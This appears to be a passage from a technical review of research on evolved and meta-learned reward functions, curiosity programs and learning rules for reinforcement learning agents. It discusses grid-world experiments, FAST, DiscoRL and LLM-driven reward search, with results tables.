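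The four families of tasks were small grid worlds, each with its own reward network. In Empty Rooms, the goal was an invisible square somewhere in four rooms. It stayed in place for a lifetime of 200 episodes and moved between lifetimes. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to return to the goal instead of exploring. Agents learned faster with this reward than with the task reward, either alone or with a count bonus added. The count bonus and a bonus for prediction error kept encouraging agents to visit unfamiliar squares after they had found the goal.

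The second family, Random ABC, had three objects whose values changed between lifetimes but stayed fixed for the 50 episodes within one. Object A's value was drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, B's from −0.5 to 0, and C's from 0 to 0.5. An episode ended when the agent touched an object. Always choosing C would earn 0.25 per episode on average, while an agent that knew the values of both A and C could choose the better one and earn about 0.40. Trying A is therefore worthwhile, even though the agent may lose up to 1 in that episode. The learned reward sent agents to A and C in the first few episodes and then to whichever was better. This was close to the best strategy that Zheng and colleagues could write by hand.

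The learned reward discouraged agents from touching B throughout. B and C both have a range of 0.5, so a new agent is equally uncertain about them, and a reward for information gain would value a first visit to either equally. But B can never be better than C, so information about B is useless. The network had learned to reward information only where it could improve a later choice. This selective reward is more useful to the agent than general curiosity, and it depends on facts about A, B and C.

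In Key-Box, the agent had to pick up a key before it could open any of three boxes, and everything changed position between episodes. Agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box, whereas those trained on the learned reward found a nearly optimal strategy. The fourth family swapped the values of A and C every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward began to penalise the agent for choosing the object that was currently best. This made its behaviour more random, and it adapted quickly when the swap came. The increase in randomness was tied to a swap schedule that held in every lifetime, rather than to a general taste for variety.

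Zheng and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. A reward network given only the current step performed much worse on all four families, since its input did not show whether the agent had already found the goal or tried an object. Scoring the reward network by single episodes instead of whole lifetimes hurt performance on every family except Empty Rooms. An episode spent trying a bad object counts only as a loss unless the score includes the later episodes that benefit from it.

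These experiments partly address the complaint about supplied features, because nobody told the network to count visits or prefer the unfamiliar. But the tasks were still designed to require exploration, since each family hid something the agent had to discover. The comparison with hand-written bonuses was also uneven, because the learned reward had been trained for 200,000 updates on the same family of tasks, while the count and prediction-error bonuses started with no knowledge of it.

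### Reward or policy

In all the searches so far, only the reward passed from one lifetime to the next, apart from settings such as learning rates, so useful knowledge had to be stored in the reward. Zheng and colleagues tested what happens without this restriction by running RL², in which the outer loop trains a whole recurrent policy, including how it explores, to score well over a lifetime.

RL² did better than the learned reward on the original tasks. Its agents could already move around the grid and search sensibly from the first step, while agents with the learned reward began at random and had to learn even how to reach an object. Once the learned-reward agents had learned, the two methods performed similarly. The learned reward outperformed MAML, another method of passing on a policy, which starts each agent with weights that adapt quickly to a new task.

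The ranking changed when the methods were tested on different kinds of agents. Zheng and colleagues took the reward network trained on Random ABC and gave it to agents whose controls were reversed, so that "left" moved them right. These agents still learned well, because the network rewards what happens in the world and not the action that caused it. The policies from RL² and MAML did badly with reversed controls. The reward network also worked for agents with four extra diagonal moves, and for Q-learning agents, although it had been trained on another type of learner. RL² and MAML could not be applied in those cases.

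An outer loop with no limits on what it passes on can therefore benefit from storing exploration in the policy when its agents all have the same body, and in the reward when their bodies or learning methods vary. But this kind of transfer is only weak evidence that the drive is general, because the new agents faced the same three objects with the same ranges of values. A reward that discourages touching B would mislead them in a world where B was the best of the three.

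### Rewards that change with age

Animals do not have the same interests throughout their lives, and Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, searched for reward functions that change during training. The agent always received the task reward. On top of it came three bonuses, each modelled on a stage of human development:

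- Agency, for infants finding out that they can affect things, pays 1 whenever the agent's action changes its position, its direction or what it is carrying.
- Novelty, for older infants, is the count bonus 1/√N.
- Reactivity, for the adolescent's sensitivity to reward, pays more the closer the agent is to the goal.

The outer loop chose a weight for each bonus at five points in training, with straight lines in between, which makes 15 numbers. Four evolutionary algorithms searched for the best schedule, using populations of 12 over 15 generations. Fitness was the trained agent's average task reward, without any bonuses. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba then trained ten new agents with each winning schedule. There were two tasks, both grid worlds in which the agent must find a key and unlock a door, and each had its own search. The average scores were:

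| Schedule | DoorKey-6x6 | KeyCorridorS3R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Evolved with L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |
| Evolved with DE | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| Evolved with CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| Evolved with xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |

The best schedule beat the task reward by 11% on the first task and by under 4% on the second. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba ran no significance tests, explaining that ten agents might be too few. If the runs are treated as independent, the published standard deviations put the two gaps at about 1.5 and 0.7 standard errors. Each gap is also for the best of four schedules, so chance could account for either. On KeyCorridorS3R1, three of the four evolved schedules did worse than the task reward, and with two of them, seven of the ten agents scored zero.

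Across two tasks and four algorithms, every evolved schedule gave novelty the largest weight early in training. None of the algorithms found the order that the study takes from human development, which is agency, then novelty, then reactivity. But each search judged each candidate by training a single agent with one fixed random seed. On KeyCorridorS3R1, no later generation improved on the best schedule in the first population, so the winning schedules there were lucky initial guesses.

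The weights also controlled the overall size of the bonuses, and on KeyCorridorS3R1, where the task reward was nearly sufficient, the two more successful algorithms ended up with smaller ones. Size may also help explain why a schedule with three equal, constant weights and one that followed the human order both scored zero on both tasks. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba takes these failures as evidence that timing matters. However, the agency bonus rewards every movement, and the reactivity bonus rewards being near the goal, not getting nearer. An agent can collect both for longer by not finishing the task, and the fixed schedules could not reduce them.

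### How far a selected reward carries over

Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, name three cases in which searching for a reward function should be most useful: agents that face many different environments, environments that change, and short lifetimes. In all three, the agent has less chance to learn for itself. Only the first case favors general rewards, and many searches do not use many different environments. In *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), for example, AI agents write reward functions as code for a single control task, and the system trains a policy with each. This search could produce a reward that is useful elsewhere, but only as a by-product.

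Changing the fitness measure can change which reward function evolution selects. In *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021) trained agents on the video game Pong with a reward of 0 or 1 that depended only on whether the ball was behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles or behind the agent's own paddle. There are eight such reward functions. When fitness was points won, the surviving function gave a reward of 1 only while the ball was behind the opponent's paddle. When fitness was the length of the rally, it also gave 1 while the ball was between the paddles. When fitness was points lost, it always gave 0, since an agent that learns nothing loses easily.

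*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) simulated prey and predators that had to learn all their behaviour from scratch. Each agent inherited from a parent, with mutations, the weights its reward function gave to eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators. Agents reproduced if they had enough energy and died if they starved, grew old or met a predator. There was no separate fitness score.

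After nearly 500 generations, the prey in all five runs had evolved a reward for eating and a reward for movement, which is the nearest thing in this simulation to a general drive to explore. Among the predators, the reward for movement was positive in some runs and negative in others. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that hunting offers fewer chances to eat, so predators have more need to save energy. Most prey evolved a dislike of seeing predators, but in two runs most of them evolved a liking for it, along with a strong liking for one another's company. When food was scarcer, more prey evolved to avoid company. Predators with large mouths often evolved a negative reward for eating, possibly because greedy ones wiped out their own food supply.

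In a version with harmful pits in place of predators, agents in every run evolved a liking for the sight of pits, even though they lost ten units of energy when they fell into one. Food tended to collect around the pits, probably because agents had already eaten the food elsewhere. The outer loop had selected a drive that suited where food lay in that world. In a world with food spread evenly, the same drive would only harm the agents.

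*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tested generality most directly, by trying a selected reward on a task that the search had not used. Candidate reward functions could reward four kinds of event that occur in many grid worlds: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. Each kind of event had a "need" that started at one half. When the event occurred, the need fell and the agent received a reward proportional to the drop in the need's square. Needs could also refill over time. The search chose twelve numbers: a weight, a reduction size and a refill rate for each kind of event. It used two tasks involving keys and doors, and Metoyer published the analysis plan in advance.

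The reward that CMA-ES selected paid for the first pick-up, the first drop and the first door of each episode (about 0.16, 0.24 and 0.10) and then nothing more for those events. Only the need for new views refilled. On the new task, a longer corridor with several doors, the average success rate over the course of training, across 20 agents, was:

| Reward added to the task reward | Average success |
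|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Bonus for novel states | 6.4% |
| Selected by random search | 29.8% |
| Selected by CMA-ES | 45.7% |
| Designed by hand, with events chosen for this task | 76.8% |

The selected reward also helped on the new task, far more than a bonus for novelty alone. But all three tasks require the agent to handle a key and a door, so the new task closely resembled the others. The hand-designed reward did better still. Besides exploration, it rewarded picking up keys but not other objects, and opening the one locked door but not the others. On a training task where it rewarded picking up any object and opening any door, it averaged 7%, compared with 35% for the selected reward. Metoyer's earlier paper, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), had found that rewarding the satisfaction of needs gave no exploration benefit once hand-chosen subgoals were taken into account. In these worlds,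 most of the benefit seems to come from rewarding the right events, which depend on the task.

Random search did as well as CMA-ES on the training tasks. Metoyer suggests that only a few choices mattered, such as rewarding pick-ups and doors and not letting those needs refill, and that about one random candidate in 16 would get them all right. If so, the useful drives were easy to find once someone had supplied the list of events.

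Metoyer then trained new agents with the CMA-ES reward after adding an action that set all the needs to zero at once, which gave agents the whole bonus immediately. On one of the training tasks, average success fell from 83% to 14%, below the 29% that agents achieved with no added reward. By the end of training, agents used the action on only 8% of steps, less often than if they had acted at random. But that was enough to get nearly all the available intrinsic reward without solving anything, and most of them never learned the task. The search had run in worlds without this shortcut, so selection could not remove rewards that were vulnerable to it.

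## Searches over curiosity algorithms

In *Meta-Learning Curiosity Algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched over short computer programs, whereas the outer loops described so far either set weights on features that a researcher had listed or trained a neural network that is hard to interpret. They hypothesize that curiosity evolved because it makes young animals explore, which exposes them to experiences that help them earn high rewards later in life. An outer loop might find programs that do the same for artificial agents. People can read such a program and run it unchanged in a very different environment, so this kind of search is well suited to finding a general drive.

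### How a curiosity program works

The agent has three parts. The learner is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning method that stays the same throughout the search. At each step, a curiosity program takes the current state, the agent's action and the next state, and outputs an intrinsic reward, i. A second program, the combiner, takes i, the task reward r and the fraction of the lifetime that has passed, and outputs a number, r̂. PPO learns to maximise r̂, the only reward it receives.

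Alet and colleagues built the programs from a library of small operations. Some do arithmetic, such as adding two numbers or measuring the distance between two vectors. Others are neural networks that begin each lifetime with random weights and turn a state or an action into a list of 32 numbers. Buffers store recent values, and a nearest-neighbour operation looks up stored items that resemble the current one. A "minimise" operation marks a number as an error, and after every step the program adjusts its networks to reduce that error.

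This last operation gives a program a memory. For example, the library can express random network distillation, a published method in which two networks receive the next state. The first keeps its random weights, and the second learns to copy the first one's output. The distance between the two outputs is both the second network's error and the intrinsic reward. It is small in familiar states, which the second network has been trained on, and large in new ones. The program therefore rewards novelty without storing a list of visited states.

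The operations also adapt to the environment. A network that takes in states becomes an image-processing network if the states are images and a simpler one if they are lists of numbers, so the same program can run in a maze or a simulated robot. No operation refers to anything found only in certain environments, such as a box or a worm, and the networks carry nothing over from one lifetime to the next. The language therefore cannot express a narrow drive like the one for opening boxes, and any drive this search finds will be general in form.

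### Sorting through 52,000 programs

Alet and colleagues limited programs to seven operations, partly to favour simple, understandable ones. Before evaluating any programs, they removed duplicates by comparing the outputs of pairs given the same invented data. They also removed programs whose networks could eliminate their error while ignoring the input, for example by always outputting zero. About 52,000 programs remained.

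Running every program on a difficult task would have taken decades of computing time, so the first search used a small grid world. The agent received an image of a room and could move forward or turn left or right. Each lifetime lasted 2,500 steps, and a program's score was the number of distinct cells the agent visited.

The search saved time in two further ways. First, it predicted each program's score from the scores of the ten most similar programs already tested, judging similarity by how often each program used each operation. In a check on other programs, the predictions had a correlation of only 0.54 with the true scores, but that was enough to put most of the good programs near the front of the queue. The search ran the most promising untested program 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Second, it stopped a run partway through if the program had fallen well behind the current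 leaders.

Alet and colleagues ended the search after testing 26,000 programs, half of the total. They had estimated from earlier results that this would find 88% of the best 1%. The whole search took 13 GPU-days. Most programs did poorly, and their scores differed by little more than chance. About 0.5% scored clearly higher than the rest.

### What the winning program rewards

The highest-scoring program uses only five operations. Alet and colleagues named it FAST, for Fast Action-Space Transition. It trains one network, f, to look at the state the agent has just reached and predict which action the agent took to get there. The intrinsic reward is the distance between the network's outputs for the new state and the old one:

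i = ‖f(s′) − f(s)‖.

Suppose the network gives the three actions (forward, left, right) scores of (2, 0, 0) for the old view and (0, 2, 0) for the new one. The distance between these outputs is √8, or about 2.8. If the agent walks into a wall and its view stays the same, the outputs are identical and the reward is zero. Because the network is trained on the agent's own actions, it learns to imitate the agent's policy. FAST therefore rewards moves between situations that the network associates with different actions.

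Thirteen of the top 16 programs were variants of FAST, including some that predict the action from the old state instead of the new one. The other three were variants of a program so complicated that Alet and colleagues had trouble working out what it did. It trains networks to predict the next state and then to predict backwards to the original state. It gives a higher reward when the agent moves to a very different state and when these predictions are poor, as they tend to be in unvisited places. As far as Alet and colleagues knew, nobody had proposed either program before.

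FAST is an odd sort of curiosity because, like the constant penalties in some of the earlier searches, it makes agents explore without rewarding novelty itself. Its formula does not count visits or measure what the agent has learned. An agent that turned left and right forever between two views could in principle keep earning reward, because the network would learn to associate each view with a different action. The agents evidently did not do this for most of their 2,500 steps, since they covered more of the room than agents with other programs. FAST seems to succeed because, in this world, moving between views that call for different actions usually takes the agent somewhere new.

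### Exploration was the target

The main limitation of this experiment is that the first search scored programs by the number of cells their agents visited, so it selected for exploration directly rather than for food, survival or success at a task. The search shows that short programs can make agents explore, but it cannot show that an outer loop that did not score exploration would favour them. As in the earlier reward searches, the reward was also the only place the outer loop could store a tendency to explore.

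Metoyer's search, described earlier, is a partial check because it scored rewards by success at tasks involving keys and doors. The rewards selected by CMA-ES and random search gave new views positive weights of 0.55 and 0.37, respectively. In both, the need for new views refilled, fully after 258 steps in one and 117 in the other, so the agents' interest in them kept returning. Selection for a general exploratory drive would produce this result, but the evidence is weak because a randomly drawn candidate has a one-in-four chance of having both a positive weight on new views and a need that refills. The search scores were also noisy, and all three of the best CMA-ES candidates scored lower when Metoyer retrained agents with new random seeds.

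The language that Alet and colleagues used also ruled out several kinds of curiosity in advance. It could express prediction error, and also disagreement among several networks trained on the same experience, which is a rough substitute for information gain. Alet and colleagues list several methods it did not cover:

- learning progress
- bonuses based on counting visits
- methods in which the agent sets its own goals or learns a varied set of skills
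- curiosity about particular objects

"Meta-learning curiosity algorithms" does not discuss empowerment. Calculating empowerment requires finding the distribution over actions that maximises the mutual information between those actions and later observations, and none of the operations in the library performs this optimisation. FAST's success is therefore not evidence that it would beat learning progress or empowerment in a search that included all three.

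### A curiosity that fades with age

To use the programs on tasks that have their own reward, Alet and colleagues needed a combiner. They searched about 2,500 candidates of up to five operations on lunar lander, a task in which the agent learns to land a spacecraft. For the curiosity program, they used the winner of a preliminary search, which resembled random network distillation. The best combiner was

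r̂ = [(1 + i − τ)·i + τ·r] / (1 + i),

where τ is the fraction of the lifetime that has passed. This is a weighted average of the intrinsic reward and the task reward. The weight on i is (1 + i − τ)/(1 + i), and the weight on r is τ/(1 + i). The weight on i changes over a lifetime as follows:

| Fraction of lifetime passed | Weight on curiosity if i = 0.1 | Weight on curiosity if i = 1 |
|---|---|---|
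| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 75% |
| 1 | 9% | 50% |

At the start of its life, an agent learns only from curiosity rewards. These rewards were usually much smaller than 1, so by the end of its life the agent learns almost entirely from the task reward.

This schedule makes sense for an outer loop that adds up task reward over a lifetime, because the agent has longer to use what it discovers early. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba's evolved schedules also gave novelty its largest weight early on. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern in learned training objectives that depend on how much of an agent's lifetime has passed. These objectives shifted from optimism to pessimism during training, and evolutionary optimisation was critical to finding ones that made good use of the time information. If the optimism extends to untried actions, the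 shift would have much the same effect as curiosity that fades.

The combiner also provides some evidence, which the first search could not, that curiosity can survive selection for success at a task. The same language could easily express a combiner that ignores curiosity and passes on the task reward, but the best one found starts with curiosity alone. However, this search used only one task.

With this combiner, an agent's curiosity fades with age, whether or not exploring is still useful. Halfway through its life, the agent still has a strong drive to explore even if there is nothing left to find. Towards the end it has little curiosity, even if the world has just changed and it needs to explore again. Lunar lander, like most standard tasks, keeps the same rules throughout an agent's lifetime, so the search didn't test whether agents could adapt to a late change.

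The drive does not disappear completely, because the intrinsic part of r̂ is still i²/(1 + i) at the end of the lifetime. With i = 0.1, that is about 0.009, far smaller than a task reward of 1. If someone removes the task reward, however, the intrinsic part becomes the only reward, and it still increases with i. An agent that continued to learn could then go back to seeking whatever the curiosity program rewards. If the agent ran past its expected lifetime and the clock was not reset, the weight on curiosity would become negative once τ exceeded 1 + i, and the agent would learn to avoid what it had sought earlier.

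### From a grid world to robots

Alet and colleagues tested 2,000 programs from the grid world on lunar lander and on acrobot, in which the agent swings a two-part pendulum upright. The lifetimes were 37,500 and 50,000 steps, and the agent received lists of numbers instead of images. The threshold for a clearly good score in the grid world was 400, and more than 90% of the programs that scored above it also did well on these tasks. The best programs outperformed three published methods written by people on acrobot and performed about as well as them on lunar lander.

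They then tried the best 16 programs on two simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" and a one-legged "hopper", with lifetimes of 500,000 steps and continuous movements instead of a short list of actions. For comparison, they used the same three published methods and four simple baselines, in which the intrinsic reward was always 0, always 1, always −1 or random noise. With two runs per program, the intervals for the mean reward per episode, which extend one standard deviation either way, were:

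| Source of intrinsic reward | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baselines | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Programs found by the search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Published methods | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

The discovered programs did about as well as the published methods and much better than the baselines. They generalised well despite being selected in a single room, which is stronger evidence of a general drive than any of the reward functions that referred to particular events or objects.

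The results show that a good curiosity signal is better than a bad one when the agent has to learn from it, but they do not show how much curiosity adds to ordinary learning, because all the agents used the combiner from lunar lander. When the intrinsic reward is always zero, this combiner outputs τ·r, so the baseline agent starts life with almost no reward instead of the full task reward. A useless curiosity program similarly wastes much of the agent's early life, which must account for some of the agreement between scores in the grid world and on the later tasks.

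### Learning rules found by machine

Other researchers have used the outer loop to produce the learning rule itself, the procedure that changes an agent's policy in response to experience. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) found that a rule trained entirely on toy environments could teach agents to play Atari games. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2025, *Nature*) scaled up this approach.

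In the newer system, DiscoRL, a large population of agents learns in many environments at once. Each agent's network outputs a policy along with extra predictions that have no assigned meaning. A second network, shared by all the agents, receives their predictions and rewards and determines how to update the agents. The shared network starts out random, so its updates don't help the agents at first. The outer loop estimates how well the agents perform after their updates and adjusts the shared network to improve that performance. Once frozen, the shared network can train new agents in new environments.

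One version of the rule learned from 57 Atari games and then trained agents successfully in two other collections of environments. A second version, Disco103, learned from all 103 environments and also worked in Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, three games that neither version had learned from. Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores.

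An outer loop could also store a tendency to explore in a learning rule. For example, a rule might keep an agent's choices varied until it has tried everything, without rewarding exploration. Oh and colleagues report that the extra predictions anticipate large rewards and the future randomness of the agent's own policy, but their project website does not mention anything like an exploration bonus. The rule is a neural network, so researchers can't look for a curiosity term in it as they could in one of Alet's programs. Gaspard's description suggests that the rule is unlikely to count visits, because it receives the agent's actions, rewards and predictions but not its observations, so it could detect novelty only through the predictions.

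Gaspard also compared Disco103 with DQN, an older method that explores by taking random actions, which here became less frequent over the first 32,768 steps. With small networks and 4 million steps of training, DQN did better on acrobot, averaging −82 against Disco103's −97, and on lunar lander, averaging 188 against 94. Disco103 did better on two of the four Atari games. If the rule contains a sophisticated way of exploring, it gave no consistent advantage over random actions here, although Oh and colleagues had developed the rule with much larger agents.

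Gaspard's main experiment trained a new rule on 16 games that were made from random neural networks and gave a reward at every step. Agents using this rule were slow to learn acrobot, where they lose a point for each step until they reach the goal. After 500,000 steps they almost never succeeded, but by 4 million steps four out of five had learned to. Gaspard suggests that the training games included too few problems that require long-term reasoning. The result comes from a single, inexpensive run, but it fits the idea that an outer loop builds in persistent exploration only if the environments it trains on require it.

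### Rewards and rules written by language models

The latest searches use large language models to write and modify code. *Beyond Scripted Search* describes several methods that do this for reward functions. Eureka takes the best reward function from each batch and uses a model to improve it. REvolve keeps a population of reward functions, which a model mutates or combines, and RF-Agent organises its attempts as a search tree. In the paper's comparison, each method could try only 72 reward functions for movement tasks and 128 for other tasks, far fewer than the 26,000 programs in the search that found FAST. Such small searches rely heavily on what the language model learned in training.

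The research literature used to train language models describes novelty bonuses, so a model might include one in its first draft of the code. Finding one in the winning code would therefore not prove that selection had favoured it. General drives would also be of little use in many of these searches. *EvoNav* (2026) evolves rewards for robot navigation, starting with a simplified reward from earlier work on the same problem. *READY* (2026) evolves rewards for optimisation algorithms, with a separate reward for each task. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) selects rewards by how closely the trained agent's behaviour matches a demonstration, so the agent gets no credit for going anywhere the demonstrator did not. The papers' descriptions of their searches do not mention whether a general exploration bonus appeared.

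The most relevant study is *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026), which evolved complete learning rules. Over ten generations, the language models GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus rewrote parts of existing rules or combined two rules. Each new rule trained agents from scratch on five tasks, with five runs per task. A rule's fitness was the best score its agents reached during training, averaged over runs and tasks. Two of the tasks gave no useful reward until the agent reached a goal, so exploration could improve fitness.

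One of the two best rules rewards something close to control. The agent uses a learned model of the world to imagine a few steps ahead and gives each step a desirability score, based mainly on the predicted task reward. It then adds a "controllability" term, which is larger when a small change in its action would change that score a lot. This term differs from empowerment because it measures influence over desirability, not over future observations in general, but it still favours situations in which the agent's choices matter. Its stated purpose is to give the agent something to learn from when task rewards are rare.

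The same rule also discourages uncertainty, whereas a curious agent would be drawn to places where its model is unreliable. The rule estimates how reliable each prediction is and subtracts a penalty from the desirability score when confidence is low. This stops the agent from pursuing rewards that exist only because of errors in its model.

It is hard to tell whether selection favoured either feature. Sygkounas and colleagues did not test the rule without its controllability term. The other winning rule, which has no such term, scored higher on six of the ten evaluation tasks and lower on two. The instructions for modifying the rules also included the line "Do not redesign exploration" and allowed the language models to change at most one number controlling how much agents explored, so the search was unlikely to discover a new exploration drive.

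Extra terms in evolved code may contribute very little. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) evolved programs for finding strategies in games such as poker, then removed the programs' components one at a time. One program gradually changed its settings as it ran. Without this schedule, its strategies were roughly a quarter easier to exploit on the games used in the search, but about 4% harder to exploit on other games. The schedule was in the winning program because it suited the training games.

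## When learners explore without a built-in drive

The perfect planner in the box example explored exactly as much as the information was worth. A drive adds nothing to such an agent, and one strong enough to make it explore too long would lower its fitness. If this is right, the drives in the earlier reward searches were selected because of the agents' weaknesses, and an outer loop with more capable learners should be less likely to select them.

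### Drives as a remedy for limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, made the argument precise by comparing the best agents a designer could build under different restrictions. The designer chooses a reward function and, within the limits of computing resources, other settings such as how far ahead the agent plans. If the designer can choose any reward function, the best choice does at least as well as fitness, as before, and Sorg and colleagues conjecture that in many environments it does strictly better.

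Without those limits, the designer can give the agent any rule for turning its history into its next action. The designer can then directly choose any behaviour that another reward function would have produced, so the choice of reward function makes no difference to the best achievable fitness. The 2010 paper presents this as a conjecture too, but Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, treats it as a consequence of the definitions, which seems right. Selection would therefore not favour giving an unlimited agent a drive, but it would not remove a drive that never led the agent to a worse choice.

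The first experiment varied one limit, the depth of planning. The world was the three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors from the earlier foraging experiment, except that the agent could always see the worm. It learned a model of the world and valued each action by looking d steps ahead:

Q_d(s,a) = Σ_{s′} T̂(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γ max_{a′} Q_{d−1}(s′,a′)], with Q_0 = 0.

Here T̂(s′|s,a) is the agent's estimate of the chance that action a leads from s to s′. If the agent is rewarded only for eating and the worm is too far away, every action has the same value and the agent picks at random. It needs to look ahead at most eight steps: six moves from the end of one outer corridor to the end of the other, one to eat, and one to collect the reward for having eaten.

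For each planning depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best combination of a reward for eating and the recency bonus. At depth 0 the agent does not plan, so no reward can influence it and the bonus had no benefit. At intermediate depths the benefit was large, because the bonus replaced random wandering with a systematic search. In some cases it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning. From depth 8, an agent rewarded only for eating already behaved optimally, so the bonus again had no benefit. Improving a very weak learner can therefore strengthen selection for a drive at first, before further improvement removes that selection.

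The second experiment was the hidden-worm task described earlier, where planning further ahead could not make up for the agent's lack of memory. Sorg and colleagues ran agents with the same reward weights for 200,000 steps and added an agent that tracks where the worm might be and plans accordingly. This belief-tracking agent ate 0.1153 worms per step, compared with 0.0745 for the agent with the recency bonus, so better memory increased fitness more than the drive did and made the drive unnecessary.

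Two further experiments gave the agent a faulty model. In one world, the agent's sensors could not distinguish the two squares of a dark room, and an agent with a reward for eating alone kept going in and out on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. In the other world, a fan blew the agent away from the worm, but the agent's model could not represent the link between the wind and the worm's position. The reward functions could include a small bonus for rarely tried actions and a term for the errors in the agent's model. The table gives worms eaten per step:

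| Reward function | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found for the fan | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Benchmark for a near-optimal or optimal agent | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Each reward function worked almost as well in the other world as in its own, which is some evidence that a drive can be general when it corrects a weakness the agent has in every world. But the drive was nearly the opposite of curiosity. Both reward functions weighted model error at about −0.97 and novelty at only about 0.05, so the agent learned to avoid places it could not predict and take a longer route around them.

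In the last experiment, on the acrobot pendulum task, a reward for the height of the tip helped a Q-learning agent at every resolution of its state representation except the coarsest. This reward has little use in tasks other than swinging up a pendulum.

These experiments show that particular rewards can compensate for particular limits in an agent. They do not establish the broader conjecture, because Sorg and colleagues did not find the best settings for each agent before changing its reward. They also designed the reward features with the agents' weaknesses in mind, and they built four of the five worlds themselves.

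### Exploration as a learned strategy

An outer loop can approximate the unlimited agent on simple tasks, though no engineer can build the agent itself. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method that Zheng and colleagues later compared with learned rewards. A recurrent network goes through a long series of trials, each with several episodes in one randomly drawn task. At every step it receives the state of the world, its last action, the reward and a signal for whether the episode has ended. Its memory carries over between episodes within a trial and resets when a new trial begins.

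The outer loop adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over a whole trial, so the network can learn to explore without a bonus for novelty or information. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) used much the same method to study whether networks could learn to balance exploring and exploiting.

The standard test is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several arms, each with an unknown chance of giving a reward. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the network of Duan and colleagues collected a total reward of 83.5 on average, against 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method based on the optimal solution to a closely related problem. Always choosing the arm with the best record yielded 77.1. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network collected 438.9, less than the Gittins index's 463.7. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate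 the Gittins choices, it matched them, so the network could carry out the better strategy but the outer loop had failed to find it.

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why this training tends towards good exploration. The network can infer which task it is in only from its history. To earn the highest average reward, it must act as though it weighted every possible task by its probability given that history, then chose the action with the highest expected long-run reward. Such an agent is called Bayes-optimal.

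Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, with 20 steps per lifetime. The trained networks performed almost exactly like the ideal agents. The researchers also compared the networks' internal states with those of the ideal agents. In a simple bandit, the ideal agent needs to remember only how often each arm has succeeded and failed. From such summaries, they could reproduce the networks' outputs closely, but mapping in the other direction was less accurate, probably because the networks also stored unnecessary details such as the order of events. The result applies to tasks simple enough to have a known solution, and only if the network can represent that solution and training converges on it.

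A Bayes-optimal agent values information only when it might change a later choice. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and another gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The unknown arm's average reward on the first pull is 0.5, which is 0.1 less than the known arm's. With four pulls left, the best plan that starts with the unknown arm earns about 2.43 on average, while staying with the known arm earns 2.40. With three pulls left, the figures are 1.78 and 1.80. The agent should therefore explore with four pulls left but not with three, although it would learn the same amount from the pull. An agent with a fixed bonus of 0.2 for the unknown arm would try it even on the last pull, when the information can no longer affect a choice.

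### When selection favours not learning

Learned exploration has to earn back its cost within a lifetime. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out when it does, using a bandit with one arm that always pays 0. The other arm's average payoff, μ, stays fixed within a lifetime but varies between lifetimes, following a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ_p. Each pull also has random noise with standard deviation σ_l. In a lifetime of T pulls, the agent tries the uncertain arm n times and then commits to whichever arm looks better. The best n is

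n* = arg max_n { −n + (T − n) 𝔼[μ · p(μ̂ > 0)] },

where μ̂ is the agent's estimate of μ after those n pulls. The first term is the expected cost of exploring, and the second is the expected gain from committing to the uncertain arm when it looks good.

If there were no noise, a single pull would reveal μ. By the formula, exploring would then be worthwhile in lifetimes of at least 4 pulls when σ_p is 2, 14 when it is 1, and 237 when it is 0.5. Noise makes exploring less worthwhile because the agent needs more pulls to learn the same thing. If the task is hard enough, the best policy is never to try the uncertain arm, even when knowing its value would be very useful, because the agent would not learn it soon enough to benefit. Selection can therefore favour fixed behaviour either because the same choice is nearly always right or because there is too little time to learn which choice is right.

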